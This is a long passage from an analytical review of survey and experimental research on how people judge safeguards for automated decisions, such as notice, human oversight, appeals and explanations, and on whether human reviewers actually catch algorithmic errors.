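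The two surveys described oversight differently. In the company vignettes, the individual learned about every safeguard, and the sentence about oversight referred to "the automated decision". Someone who heard about the overseer therefore also heard that the decision was automated, which is most of what notice provides. In the government vignettes, the organisation hired its professional without telling anybody. So the company survey compared notice with something close to notice plus oversight, and adding oversight still lowered the rating.

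Finally, every government vignette showed an error rate of at least 10 per cent, while the company vignettes showed none. Respondents who have just read that a program is wrong 30 per cent of the time may welcome human oversight, while those who have read nothing about errors may not see why it is needed. The other company vignettes partly fit this explanation, because the penalty for oversight shrank or vanished once they included an outcome or a factor, but oversight never gained close to 11 points. Wang and colleagues also found that job seekers valued human involvement no more when a system wrongly rejected 30 per cent of qualified applicants than when it rejected 10 per cent. Mentioning errors at all may matter more than the error rate, but this is a guess.

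Nobody has tested which of these differences reversed the result. A researcher could do so by adding the government survey's error rates to the company vignettes and changing nothing else, then doing the same with the decisions and with the wording. Until then, the direct comparison is the better evidence on how oversight and appeals rank in public opinion, because it randomly assigned both to respondents within the same survey. However, it covers only companies, and it described oversight rather vaguely.

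### A professional hired to oversee the decision

In both surveys, respondents read that the organisation had hired a professional to oversee the decision. That sentence leaves open whether the professional looks at every case, a few cases or only the monthly figures, and whether they can overturn a decision.

Some respondents may have filled the gap by picturing a caseworker with a file, and others by picturing a manager who reviews the program's performance once a year and is closer to an auditor. Waldman and Martin acknowledge that "human in the loop" can cover a wide range of practices, and suggest that the phrase may reassure people that somebody is checking or auditing the results. Their government vignettes also make the overseer a privacy professional, which is an unusual choice for parole decisions, and respondents may have thought of someone who protects prisoners' data.

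The appeal in the company survey was more concrete, because it named a review board and made clear that the board could hear a challenge to the decision. The appeal may therefore have led oversight partly because it was the more definite promise.

This may also be why the two safeguards ranked in the opposite order in the job-seeker experiment. The human in that experiment made the hiring decision, and Wang and colleagues stress that their design specified who decides, not who supervises. People could consistently want a person to decide their case, want an appeal if that is impossible, and care little for a supervisor whose powers nobody has explained. Neither of Waldman and Martin's surveys can confirm this, because neither described a reviewer with authority over each case.

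### Why notice is a poor yardstick

If a third survey repeated the government result with a representative sample and an accurate description of human oversight, it would firmly establish that oversight ranks above notice. It would still not show how oversight ranks against appeals, audits and substantive limits.

The plainest reason is that government respondents could not rate appeals, audits, impact assessments or bans. Oversight's 11-point lead over notice is compatible with appeals being 5 points better than notice, or 30. The lead does not show how oversight compares with any of the four missing options.

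Notice is also a weak baseline for measuring another safeguard's effect. The government vignettes told citizens that a program made the decision but offered no appeal, and notice is worth little without one. A safeguard can improve on notice alone and still be worse than every serious alternative, just as a drug can beat a placebo and still be worse than existing drugs.

Notice rated about 23 points above having neither safeguard, but that gap may overstate support for notice. The vignettes with neither safeguard explicitly stated that the organisation does not notify citizens or provide oversight, rather than leaving safeguards unmentioned. Respondents may have marked those decisions down because an organisation that says this sounds negligent. If so, the 23 points reflect disapproval of the stated neglect at least as much as approval of notice.

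The company survey allows a check, because its vignettes without a safeguard did not mention safeguards. Martin and Waldman do not give a separate average for notice, but we can estimate it if we assume that each of the five safeguards appeared equally often. In the simplest version with safeguards, the average rating was 18.58. The five differences from notice, counting notice itself as zero, average -2.31. The average rating for notice alone would then be about 18.58 + 2.31 = 20.9. The matching version without safeguards averaged 25.53, so notice lowered the rating by about 4.6 points. The table repeats this arithmetic for the other versions.

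| What else the vignette contained | Average without a safeguard | Average with a random safeguard | Estimate for notice | Effect of notice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 25.53 | 18.58 | 20.9 | -4.6 |
| A factor the program used | -14.05 | -11.38 | -11.0 | +3.1 |
| The outcome | 14.14 | 19.26 | 18.0 | +3.9 |
| The outcome and a factor | -20.65 | -9.84 | -10.2 | +10.4 |

The estimates are rough because different people answered each version, so small differences mean little. Still, the effect of notice ranged from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 10 in the company survey, and was a gain of about 23 in the government survey. Martin and Waldman conclude that notice either has no effect or carries a penalty, which fits the first row but is hard to reconcile with the last.

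For the ranking, the variation matters more than the average, because measuring each safeguard against notice works only if people rate notice the same across surveys. If one survey describes notice in a way that people dislike, every other safeguard in that survey will look better by comparison. A reader who compares its results with another survey's will then credit those safeguards with an advantage that comes from how notice was described.

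Even with a perfect comparator, the surveys would have measured opinion, whereas many people want to know which safeguard prevents the most wrong decisions. The government survey could not have shown this because it fixed the error rate in advance. A program that was wrong in half its decisions was still wrong in half of them when a professional oversaw it. Adding the overseer therefore produced the 11-point gain without reducing the error rate in the vignette.

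This design suited Waldman and Martin's question because it separates the effect of oversight from the effect of fewer mistakes, but it also makes their answer risky to use for other purposes. On these estimates, an agency that replaced notice with an overseer and let its error rate double from 10 to 20 per cent would lose no legitimacy with the public.

Respondents may still have been thinking about accuracy. *Fair governance with humans and machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach) found that people gave fully machine-based decisions the lowest fairness scores in settings such as school admissions and predictive policing, partly because they assessed accuracy differently. People could likewise rate oversight highly in part because they believe reviewers catch errors. Finding out whether reviewers do so requires studying them rather than surveying more of the public.

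### From the race penalty to a legal ban

Martin and Waldman use the company survey to argue that policymakers should consider "more substantive limits on algorithmic inputs and uses rather than procedural safeguards". This recommendation goes beyond the safeguards the survey tested, and its main support is the strong reaction to programs that used race.

Respondents objected strongly to the use of race. In the version that included a factor but no outcome or safeguard, reliance on race lowered ratings by 46.57 points compared with reliance on the person's online activity. When the vignettes also gave the outcome, good outcomes in which race had played a part averaged -34.18, while bad outcomes in vignettes that mentioned no such factor averaged -4.07. Respondents thought worse of giving somebody a job partly because of race than of turning somebody down for no stated reason.

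An appeal did little to offset this. When the vignette gave no outcome, an appeal moved the rating for decisions that used race from -34.09 to -31.94, a change that could be due to chance. When the vignette gave an outcome, an appeal raised the rating by about 10 points, to -24.59 for good outcomes and -33.17 for bad ones, both still far below zero. The appeal may explain little of that increase, since the rating with notice appears to have risen about as much in the same version.

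The survey is good evidence that a procedure cannot make people accept a decision once they know that it rested on race. It gives organisations no reason to expect that an appeals process will excuse an objectionable input. Martin and Waldman's recommendation also assumes that people who disapprove of an input would approve of a law against it, which the survey did not test because no vignette described a law.

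The step may be sound, but it could fail in several ways. American law already bans employers from rejecting applicants because of their race, so respondents who read about a hiring program that used race were, in effect, reading about a company that had ignored the ban. Their anger suggests that they support the ban, but it does not show what a further rule would add or whether they would trust companies to obey it.

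Programs that relied on the day of the week lost 35.31 points, three-quarters as much as those that relied on race. Presumably respondents objected because the day has nothing to do with whether someone deserves a job or an insurance payment. Legislators can name race in a statute, but they cannot list every irrelevant fact that a program might use. Guarding against those requires an audit or impact assessment to examine what the program does. An appeal also raised the rating of decisions that used the day of the week by 8.75 points, so procedure had some value there.

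Respondents learned about the use of race from the vignettes, which introduced it with the words "It turns out". In practice, someone has to discover it, and people rarely learn which inputs a company's program used. A ban on using race could leave the program unchanged if there is no way to detect violations, particularly if other inputs stand in for race. The effect of real bans is a separate question. Martin and Waldman contrast substantive limits with procedural safeguards, which overlooks how much the limits rely on those safeguards for enforcement.

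The race penalty is also hard to compare with the effect of an appeal, because it comes from adding a disturbing fact to a vignette, while the appeal effect comes from adding some protection. The race penalty is unsurprisingly larger, but its size does not measure how much people would value a ban. Martin and Waldman partly recognise this, saying that they did not study firms that stop using discriminatory algorithms and that the penalties only imply a possible gain for firms that do.

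A fair test would tell some respondents that the law forbids the company from using race and tell others that they can appeal, with the rest of the vignette unchanged. It would also need a group that is told nothing about race or safeguards, because most people who receive an automated decision are told nothing about either. Learning of a ban might reassure respondents, or it might make them suspect a problem they had not thought of. Such suspicion is one possible reason average ratings fell from 25.53 to 18.58 when the simplest vignettes began to mention safeguards.

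## Other experiments on how people judge oversight, explanations and appeals

Waldman and Martin did not tell respondents exactly what a hired overseer does. Other researchers have described the job more precisely, and their results depend heavily on how much of the decision the overseer makes.

### A refused loan

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 267 people about Kim, who applies to a bank for a loan and gets a rejection by email a few hours later. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and varied three features of the bank's process independently:

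- Explanations. Some participants saw how much each fact about Kim had counted for or against the loan, and what would have changed the result, such as asking for 5 per cent less. The rest saw only which facts the bank had requested.
- Human oversight. Either an AI system decided every application, or a person made the final decision whenever the system had low confidence in its own.
- A right to contest. Kim either had no way to ask for a review, could object and send new information to the same system, or could ask a different person to decide afresh on the original information.

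Participants rated the information Kim had received and the fairness of the procedure on scales from -3 to +3. The paper gives test statistics without confidence intervals. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings spread around their average, with approximate 95 per cent intervals. The conversion from the test statistics assumes groups of equal size. By convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small and one of 0.5 is medium.

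| What the bank added | What participants rated | Effect in standard deviations | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Explanations | Information | 1.05 | 0.80 to 1.31 |
| A right to contest, in either form | Procedure | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Human oversight | Procedure | 0.0 | -0.24 to 0.24 |

The sample was large enough to detect the medium effect of oversight that the researchers had planned for, but they would probably have missed a small one. Because they were testing 11 hypotheses, they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0045, instead of the usual 0.05. At that threshold, a true effect of 0.2 had about an 11 per cent chance of reaching significance, and an effect of 0.3 about 35 per cent. In a Bayesian test, the data were about 7 times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had some effect. This is mainly evidence against larger effects, because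 "some effect" covers a range of sizes.

So oversight may have helped a little. But its whole interval is well below the interval for a right to contest, which is good evidence that the right to contest did more for perceived procedural fairness in this setting.

The choice of scale probably widened the gap. The scale averages seven questions, one of which asks whether the decision can be corrected, and a right to contest raised ratings on that question far more than on any other. Two other questions ask about consistency and freedom from bias, which people often expect from machines. In an exploratory analysis, oversight slightly lowered ratings on both.

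Participants felt that Kim had more of a say in the process when there was a right to contest, but still not much. The average rating for Kim's voice rose from -1.84 without that right to -0.81 or -0.65 with it, depending on its form.

### How much of the decision the person makes

The bank's employee saw only the applications where the system's confidence was low, and the description did not say whether Kim's was one of them. Many participants (75 of the 267) asked for more human involvement, whichever version they had read. One wanted a person to review every application, "not just the ones which have low confidence".

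Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, of the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods in Bonn, tested these levels of involvement separately in an experiment. They asked 1,598 Americans to rate three public procedures: ordering body searches in an area where the police expect violence, admitting pupils to a school, and matching refugees with places where they are likely to find work. Each participant read about only one level of human involvement, which was the same for all three procedures. The table gives the average fairness ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

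| Who decides | All three | Policing | School | Refugees |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A human who uses an algorithm and always does their own analysis | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| A human alone | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| A human who usually relies on the algorithm and sometimes does their own analysis | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
| An algorithm that nobody can override | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

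High human involvement ranked first and full automation last in every setting, although some of the differences within a setting could be due to chance. The pooled gap between them is 0.56 points, or about 0.36 standard deviations, based on the standard deviation that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assumed in their calculations. Part of that gap may come from the wording, because the description of full automation stated outright that the official could not override the algorithm.

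These results are mostly compatible with the loan experiment. The bank's arrangement is closest to the third row, where a person reviews some cases and the algorithm decides the rest. The score in that row is only 0.20 points, or about 0.13 standard deviations, higher than for full automation, which is well within the loan experiment's interval for oversight. Yurrita and colleagues would have had about a 4 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small.

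Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked how accurate people thought each procedure was. Expected accuracy explained much of why people rated high human involvement above a human deciding alone, but hardly any of their dislike of full automation. They suggest that the human mind may be "hardwired to feel at ease" with government by humans. Their policing results don't fit that idea well, since a police officer deciding alone scored almost the same as an algorithm that nobody could override.

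Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) gave the person a bigger role in a later study, *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They described a city's search for illegal holiday rentals to 223 people. In one version, an AI system assessed a reported property and its output triggered a warning letter. In the other, the system only screened properties, and a civil servant judged its output and decided whether to send the letter. Involving the civil servant raised perceived fairness by 1.25 points on a seven-point scale.

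The researchers attribute the contrast with the loan experiment partly to this change of role, from monitoring a system's decisions to making decisions with its advice. Their explanation fits an older experiment they cite, by Ruotong Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in which having a person supervise every algorithmic decision did not detectably improve perceived fairness. It also fits the job-seeker experiment, where applicants strongly preferred a human who made the decision. If this explanation is right, people want a human to make the decision in each case, not just review it.

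However, the holiday-rental result may overstate the benefit. Participants answered 17 questions about the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity before the single question about fairness, so they already had those qualities in mind when they answered it.

Those questions do give some idea of what people look for. Fairness ratings rose with perceived ability and integrity, but not detectably with benevolence once the other two were held constant. The average benevolence rating was below the midpoint even when a civil servant decided, at -0.49 on a scale from -3 to +3, compared with -1.68 under full automation. People seem to be able to think a process fair without finding it kind. Participants were rating the whole arrangement, so their answers do not show which qualities they would want in an individual reviewer.

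### Reasons can matter more than who decides

Perhaps people want a human involved because automated decisions usually come without a proper explanation. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested this with 4,250 people chosen to match the German population by age, gender and education. Participants read official letters about a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and admission to a master's course. Each letter either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

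The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, the plainest version just told the mother that she could not have a place. Others added one of the following:

- a statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations, which the researchers call a placebo because it explains nothing;
- the general rule for allocating places;
- the rule, and what would have changed the result (she might have received an offer if she had considered centres further away);
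- the rule, and the reason for the result (the centres she had chosen were full).

The next table shows how much each addition raised perceived fairness, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with a letter that gave no reasons. The 95 per cent interval around each figure is about 0.18 points either way.

| Reasons in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Placebo | +0.39 | +0.30 |
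| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Rule and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Rule and the reason for the result | +0.82 | +1.22 |

When no reasons were given, automated decisions scored about 0.58 points lower than human ones. Giving reasons specific to the case reduced the gap to about 0.2 points. The gap nearly disappeared for university admission, but in the daycare case it remained at 0.26 or 0.36 points, depending on the type of reason.

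Together, these figures mean that people rated an automated decision with case-specific reasons about 0.6 points higher than a human decision without reasons. An agency that sends unexplained automated refusals could therefore raise perceived fairness about twice as much by explaining them as by having staff make the decisions without giving reasons.

This suggests that experiments with unexplained decisions may overstate how much people would value oversight once they had a good explanation. It does not directly compare explanations with human oversight, because the officials in this experiment decided without a system's help.

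It also shows why notice can score badly in surveys. Letters stating that the decision was automated, which is a form of notice, scored lower than signed ones. People may dislike the automation, the bare announcement or both. Either way, a rule that requires notice but not reasons makes agencies disclose the automation without the explanation that would offset much of the dislike.

### What people want from a review

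In the loan experiment, researchers found no detectable difference in perceived procedural fairness between letting Kim send new information to the same system and having a new person review the old information. Participants did consider the human review more ethical.

In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and colleagues showed each participant several kinds of review. According to Yurrita and colleagues, participants thought the review that accepted new information was fairest because it gave the person a voice. When they had to make trade-offs, they cared more about the type of review and how long it took than about who carried it out. The preference for new information may have been clearer than in the loan experiment because participants could compare the options side by side.

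The two studies suggest that much of what people like about appeals has little to do with having a human reviewer. This is more encouraging for appeals that accept new facts than for those that only review the same file again. Still, 47 of the 267 participants in the loan experiment asked for a chance to discuss or negotiate the decision with a person, which neither form of appeal offered.

Yurrita and colleagues also expected explanations to change how much people valued a right to contest. They found no sign of this, even though an appeal is more useful to someone who knows why they were refused. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of this kind, and even participants who got no explanation knew which facts the bank had used. Or people may welcome a right to appeal without considering whether the appeal could succeed.

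### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in more than the reviewer's role, as the next table shows.

| Experiment | What the human does | What happens to the person | Who answered | Effect of human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Decides cases where the system is unsure | The bank refuses the loan | 267 English speakers recruited online | None detected |
| Policing, schools and refugees | Four levels, from nothing to the whole decision | Unknown | 1,598 Americans recruited online | Clear if high, slight if low |
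| Official letters | Makes the whole decision | A refusal in the daycare case | 4,250 Germans | Clear without reasons, small with them |
| Holiday rentals | Decides after the system's screening | The city sends a warning | 223 people recruited online in richer countries | Clear |

Whether people know the outcome probably matters most when they judge appeals. Kim had already been refused the loan, so an appeal had an obvious use. Appeals in the company survey likewise helped mainly when the decision went against the person. The loan experiment may therefore make appeals look better than a survey about applicants who do not yet know their result would. Kim was also fictional, and people whose own loan had been refused might react differently.

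The choice of respondents also affects the ratings, though it's hard to say how much it affects the ranking. Older people gave lower fairness ratings in the American experiment, but slightly higher ones in two of the three German cases. Women gave lower ratings than men in both countries. These are differences in how fair people find official decisions generally, and they don't show that any group is more reassured by a human reviewer.

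Differences in how the studies asked about fairness are harder to dismiss. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked directly how fair the procedure was, Henning and Langenbach averaged a question about the outcome with one about the person's treatment, and the loan experiment's seven-part scale included an explicit question about correction. A safeguard can therefore rank higher on one of these measures than on another even if people's views of it are the same.

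Of these four experiments, only the one about Kim's loan included both human oversight and appeals, and its oversight was weak. Its result fits the order of preference that the job-seeker experiment and the company survey suggested: a human who decides, then a right to appeal, then a human who only checks the system's work. That order is still tentative. None of the four experiments tested audits or legal bans, so they don't show where either would rank.

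### Reassurance without protection

High ratings are worth having. Both Max Planck papers cite research linking perceived fairness with cooperation and compliance with the law, and an agency that people distrust may struggle to use even an accurate system. But none of the four experiments measured whether anybody complied with a decision or how many errors a safeguard prevented.

Participants rated only descriptions of procedures. The description rated highest in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study stated that the official would "always conduct his or her own analysis". A real agency could make the same promise while its staff approved the algorithm's output in seconds, and the public would have no way of knowing.

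In the placebo letters, a sentence saying that the decision followed the regulations raised fairness ratings for human decisions by 0.39 points, nearly half as much as a real explanation did. For university admissions decided by a human, it raised ratings about as much as a real explanation. Yet the sentence gave applicants nothing to check or challenge, and it could have appeared in a wrongful refusal as easily as in a correct one.

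People's beliefs about accuracy can't replace measurements of it. In the American experiment, participants expected a human alone and an algorithm alone to be about equally accurate, although Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a long line of research in which statistical models usually predict better than people. Participants also found a human who usually relied on the algorithm about as fair as a human alone. These fairness ratings alone don't justify an agency automating most of its work, because participants had no information about how many wrong decisions either arrangement would produce.

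Yurrita and colleagues recommend that designers aim for fairness ratings that are high only when the system is fair. An experimenter could test for this by showing people records from two review processes, one that catches errors and one that doesn't, and checking whether they rate the two differently. If they don't, a popular safeguard could do harm, because someone who wrongly believes that a careful official has checked their case has less reason to appeal.

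## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

Human oversight reduces errors only if reviewers correct more wrong decisions than they add. They can fail to do so through automation bias or its opposite, algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides automation bias into errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, where someone acts on wrong advice despite evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a system's recommendations after seeing that it can be wrong. A reviewer with this tendency rejects some bad advice, but also a lot of good advice.

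Whether reviewers rely on a system too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion) depends partly on the task. Much of the older research on automation bias studied flying and medical diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer. Researchers have mostly found aversion in prediction tasks, such as forecasting how a student will do on a course or whether a defendant will be rearrested. Nobody can know these outcomes in advance, so even a good system is often visibly wrong. Checking whether someone meets the income limit for a benefit resembles the first kind of task, while lending, hiring and parole decisions resemble the second.

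### Recruiters and bankers who mostly ignored the advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether professionals would stop a system from discriminating. The experiment involved 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

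The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they could measure. In February 2023, they had 528 members of the public do two tasks. The first, which stood in for a job, was to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. In the second, which stood in for a loan, each person received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to give back to the lender.

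The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

That summer, each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. For 951 of the professionals, a computer system graded the applicants and showed how each characteristic had counted towards the grade. About half of these professionals had the fair system and half had the generic one. The researchers told them which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The other 460 professionals decided without a system.

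The warning made no detectable difference. The professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one and afterwards rated the two equally fair.

However, the overseers did not follow either system much. Even when a system gave its strongest recommendation, they chose the applicant it preferred only about 55 per cent of the time, little more than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that they had found algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The Centre's own page on the study, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), emphasises that overseers were equally likely to follow either system, which a reader could easily take to mean that they approved whatever the computer suggested.

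The grades still had some influence. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a longer account of the experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) estimate that when professionals decided without a system, being a woman rather than a man raised an applicant's chance of selection by about 4 percentage points. In a pair that differed only in gender, the professionals would therefore choose the woman about 54 per cent of the time. This preference disappeared with the fair system, and with the generic system choices moved towards men and away from Italians.

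It is unclear how far the generic system moved choices towards men. The conference paper and the summary of the longer report both say it produced a bias against women, but the longer report's detailed results describe a smaller bias against men overall and a reversal among male professionals. On either account, the reviewers let some of the system's discrimination through.

The reviewers may still have reduced the system's discrimination, because the study compared them with professionals who had no system, not with a system that decided alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system prefers the man in 80 per cent of mixed pairs and that reviewers follow it 55 per cent of the time, whoever it prefers. They would then choose the man in 53 per cent of pairs. That is worse for women than the roughly 46 per cent chosen by professionals without a system, but much better than the 80 per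 cent that the system would have chosen alone.

Reviewers who override advice almost at random also lose most of its benefit. The next table compares the performance of the applicants they chose with that of the applicants the system recommended.

| Average performance | No system | Fair system | Generic system |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hiring: sums completed by the chosen applicant | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
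| Hiring: sums completed by the recommended applicant | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Lending: amount repaid by the chosen applicant | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lending: amount repaid by the recommended applicant | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Professionals without a system did no better than random choice, and access to a system did not significantly improve their choices. They would have done better by always following it. But the table probably overstates the systems' performance, because the researchers trained them on the same 528 applicants and had no separate test group.

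The experiment also gave the reviewers only the six characteristics that the generic system used, and they could not talk to an applicant or check a reference. A recruiter's experience may not help much in guessing how quickly a stranger adds up numbers. The results are therefore good evidence about reviewers who have the same limited information as the system, but weaker evidence about those who have more.

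The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals afterwards. Most were positive about using AI at work, particularly for analysing data, but they doubted it could judge qualities such as how someone came across in an interview, and thought they were better than it was at assessing a particular person's situation. They also complained that they never learned whether their choices or the system's had been right, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system.

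The interviewees' answers on fairness are more worrying for anyone who relies on reviewers to prevent discrimination. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. Such a reviewer may catch a mistake that would cost the company money but accept a biased recommendation that suits the company.

### How the chance to adjust can increase use and reduce accuracy

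*Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, describes an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova on a simpler form of oversight, in which the reviewer can alter a number. In autumn 2021, 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students could get an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers matched the two sources so that their estimates were almost identical, and told the students that both were equally accurate on average.

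When the students could not adjust the model's estimate, they chose the model 66 per cent of the time. Letting them adjust it raised this by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate.

These results are compatible because people choose a source before they see its errors. Knowing that they can correct a bad estimate makes the model seem less risky, so more people accept it. But these students could not tell which estimates were bad. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust the worst estimates, they tended to change them by less.

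A likely reason is that the largest errors concerned people whose profiles were misleading. Suppose the model predicts a score of 60 for two students. The first has an unusual profile and scores 62, while the second has an ordinary profile and scores 90. A reviewer notices the unusual profile and raises the first prediction to 70, increasing the error from 2 points to 8. The second prediction looks reasonable, so the reviewer raises it only to 62, and the error falls from 30 to 28. The average error rises from 16 to 18, even though the reviewer moved both predictions in the right direction.

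Among students who used the model's estimates in the real experiment, predictions were less accurate with adjustment than without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. These students mostly left large errors alone, which matters more for oversight because catching those errors is the main reason for having a reviewer.

Letting staff adjust a system's predictions could improve an organisation's accuracy overall, even if the adjustments make those predictions slightly worse, because more staff may then use the system. Suppose staff predictions miss by 25 points on average, the system's by 17, and adjusted ones by 18. If half the staff use a fixed system and the rest ignore it, the average miss is 21 points. If 80 per cent use an adjustable one, it is 19.4. This benefit arises only where staff can decline to use the system and some would do so if they could not adjust it.

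### Call screeners who noticed wrong scores

The best evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff at a child-welfare hotline there decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score the risk to the child from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of the child's removal from home is high enough, the tool recommends an investigation, and workers need a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

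The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs, partly because database queries wrongly returned zeros. Most scores were still correct or close to it, but some were wrong enough to change the recommendation. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is evidence from real decisions that reviewers can catch some of a system's errors.

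De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that screening decisions changed markedly after the county introduced the tool, so it did influence the staff. If workers had ignored it and decided entirely from the call and the family's records, their decisions would still have matched correct scores better than incorrect ones, without anybody noticing an error. They seem to have combined the score with other information and given it less weight when the two conflicted.

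The staff could do this because they had heard the call and could look at the same records that the tool was misreading. For example, if a database query wrongly counted a family's earlier contacts with the agency as zero, a worker might see those contacts in the file. Neither the recruiters nor the students had similar information.

The fault in the county's tool was also easier to catch than many other errors. The study counts a score as wrong when it differs from what the tool should have calculated. A correctly calculated score can still be badly wrong about a particular child, and the study cannot show how often workers notice. If a model consistently overstates the risk to children in poor families because public records cover those families more fully, a worker who checks the records will find that they agree with the score.

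Reviewers may also catch errors in one direction more than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on judges in Maryland, who received sentencing recommendations that sometimes contained human mistakes. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences, a pattern that protected defendants. Reviewers in a benefit office who worry mainly about fraud could show the opposite pattern, catching wrongful payments and overlooking wrongful refusals.

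### Decisions made with staff and without them

A simpler approach is to compare the error rate of decisions a computer made alone with that of decisions involving staff. Michigan's unemployment agency did this when it reviewed past findings that claimants had committed fraud. It found errors in a larger share of the wholly automated findings than of those involving staff, so staff seem to have caught many of the computer's mistakes.

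But the automated and staff-reviewed groups may have contained different cases. Suppose a system automatically decides against anyone who fails to answer a letter, and sends the rest to staff. People may have missed the letter because they had moved house, and many of them will be innocent. The automated group would then contain more errors even if staff approved everything they received. The comparison could also understate how many errors staff prevented if it covers only findings of fraud, because it would omit the people whom staff cleared. To separate the effect of the reviewers from the mix of cases, an agency would have to assign similar cases at random to staff review or automation, then check both groups against independent evidence.

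Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by giving everyone comparable cases. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of many such experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was more accurate than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

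This fits the results from the recruiters, who could have earned more by following the system. It is also a problem for human oversight as a safeguard, since organisations usually adopt a system because they believe it is more accurate than their staff. However, a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still prevent a few disastrous errors, which most experiments would count the same as any other error.

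All these results predate the current generation of AI systems. The Allegheny tool went into use in 2016, Sele and Chugunova ran their experiment in 2021, and the recruiters and bankers took part in 2023. The systems in these studies produced scores, grades or estimates, whereas a language model can also write a persuasive argument for its recommendation. That argument could help a reviewer find a false premise, or it could make a wrong answer more convincing. The older results don't show which effect is larger.

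### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents from around the world. He argues that governments have adopted human oversight without checking whether people can do it. In his view, people generally cannot provide the oversight these documents call for, and the promise of oversight makes it easier to use systems that governments should have rejected.

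For the first flaw, he cites evidence that some reviewers trust a system too readily and others override it badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Giving these judges more freedom to override the score would probably have made the inequality worse.

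Green also explains why catching the system's errors is so hard. An agency buys a system because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to judge when the system is wrong. This can be harder than making a prediction unaided, particularly if the reviewer can't tell how the system reached its answer.

The second flaw would remain even if reviewers became better at their job. Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers for a poor investigation, as did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers had made a serious mistake, but they had not chosen the system, and their role in the process allowed those who had chosen it to blame them instead.

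Some systems are also harmful when they work as intended. A reviewer can correct a false match, but that does not address the objection that police should not scan crowds at all. Green argues that better review could make such a system harder to oppose, because its supporters could point to the review as proof that the system is safe.

He would shift the burden of proof to government agencies, which would have to publish a written justification before using an algorithm in an important decision. The agency would first have to show that the use did not cross a "red line", such as police use of facial recognition, which he would ban. It would then assess how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy. The algorithm can do most of the deciding when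 it is trustworthy and the decision needs little judgement. In cases between these, people should keep making the decision unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

If the agency wanted to rely on human oversight, it would also have to show that the oversight worked. Green suggests testing it first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, then with the professionals who would do the job, and monitoring it after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's case before the agency could use the system. Green's proposal draws partly on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

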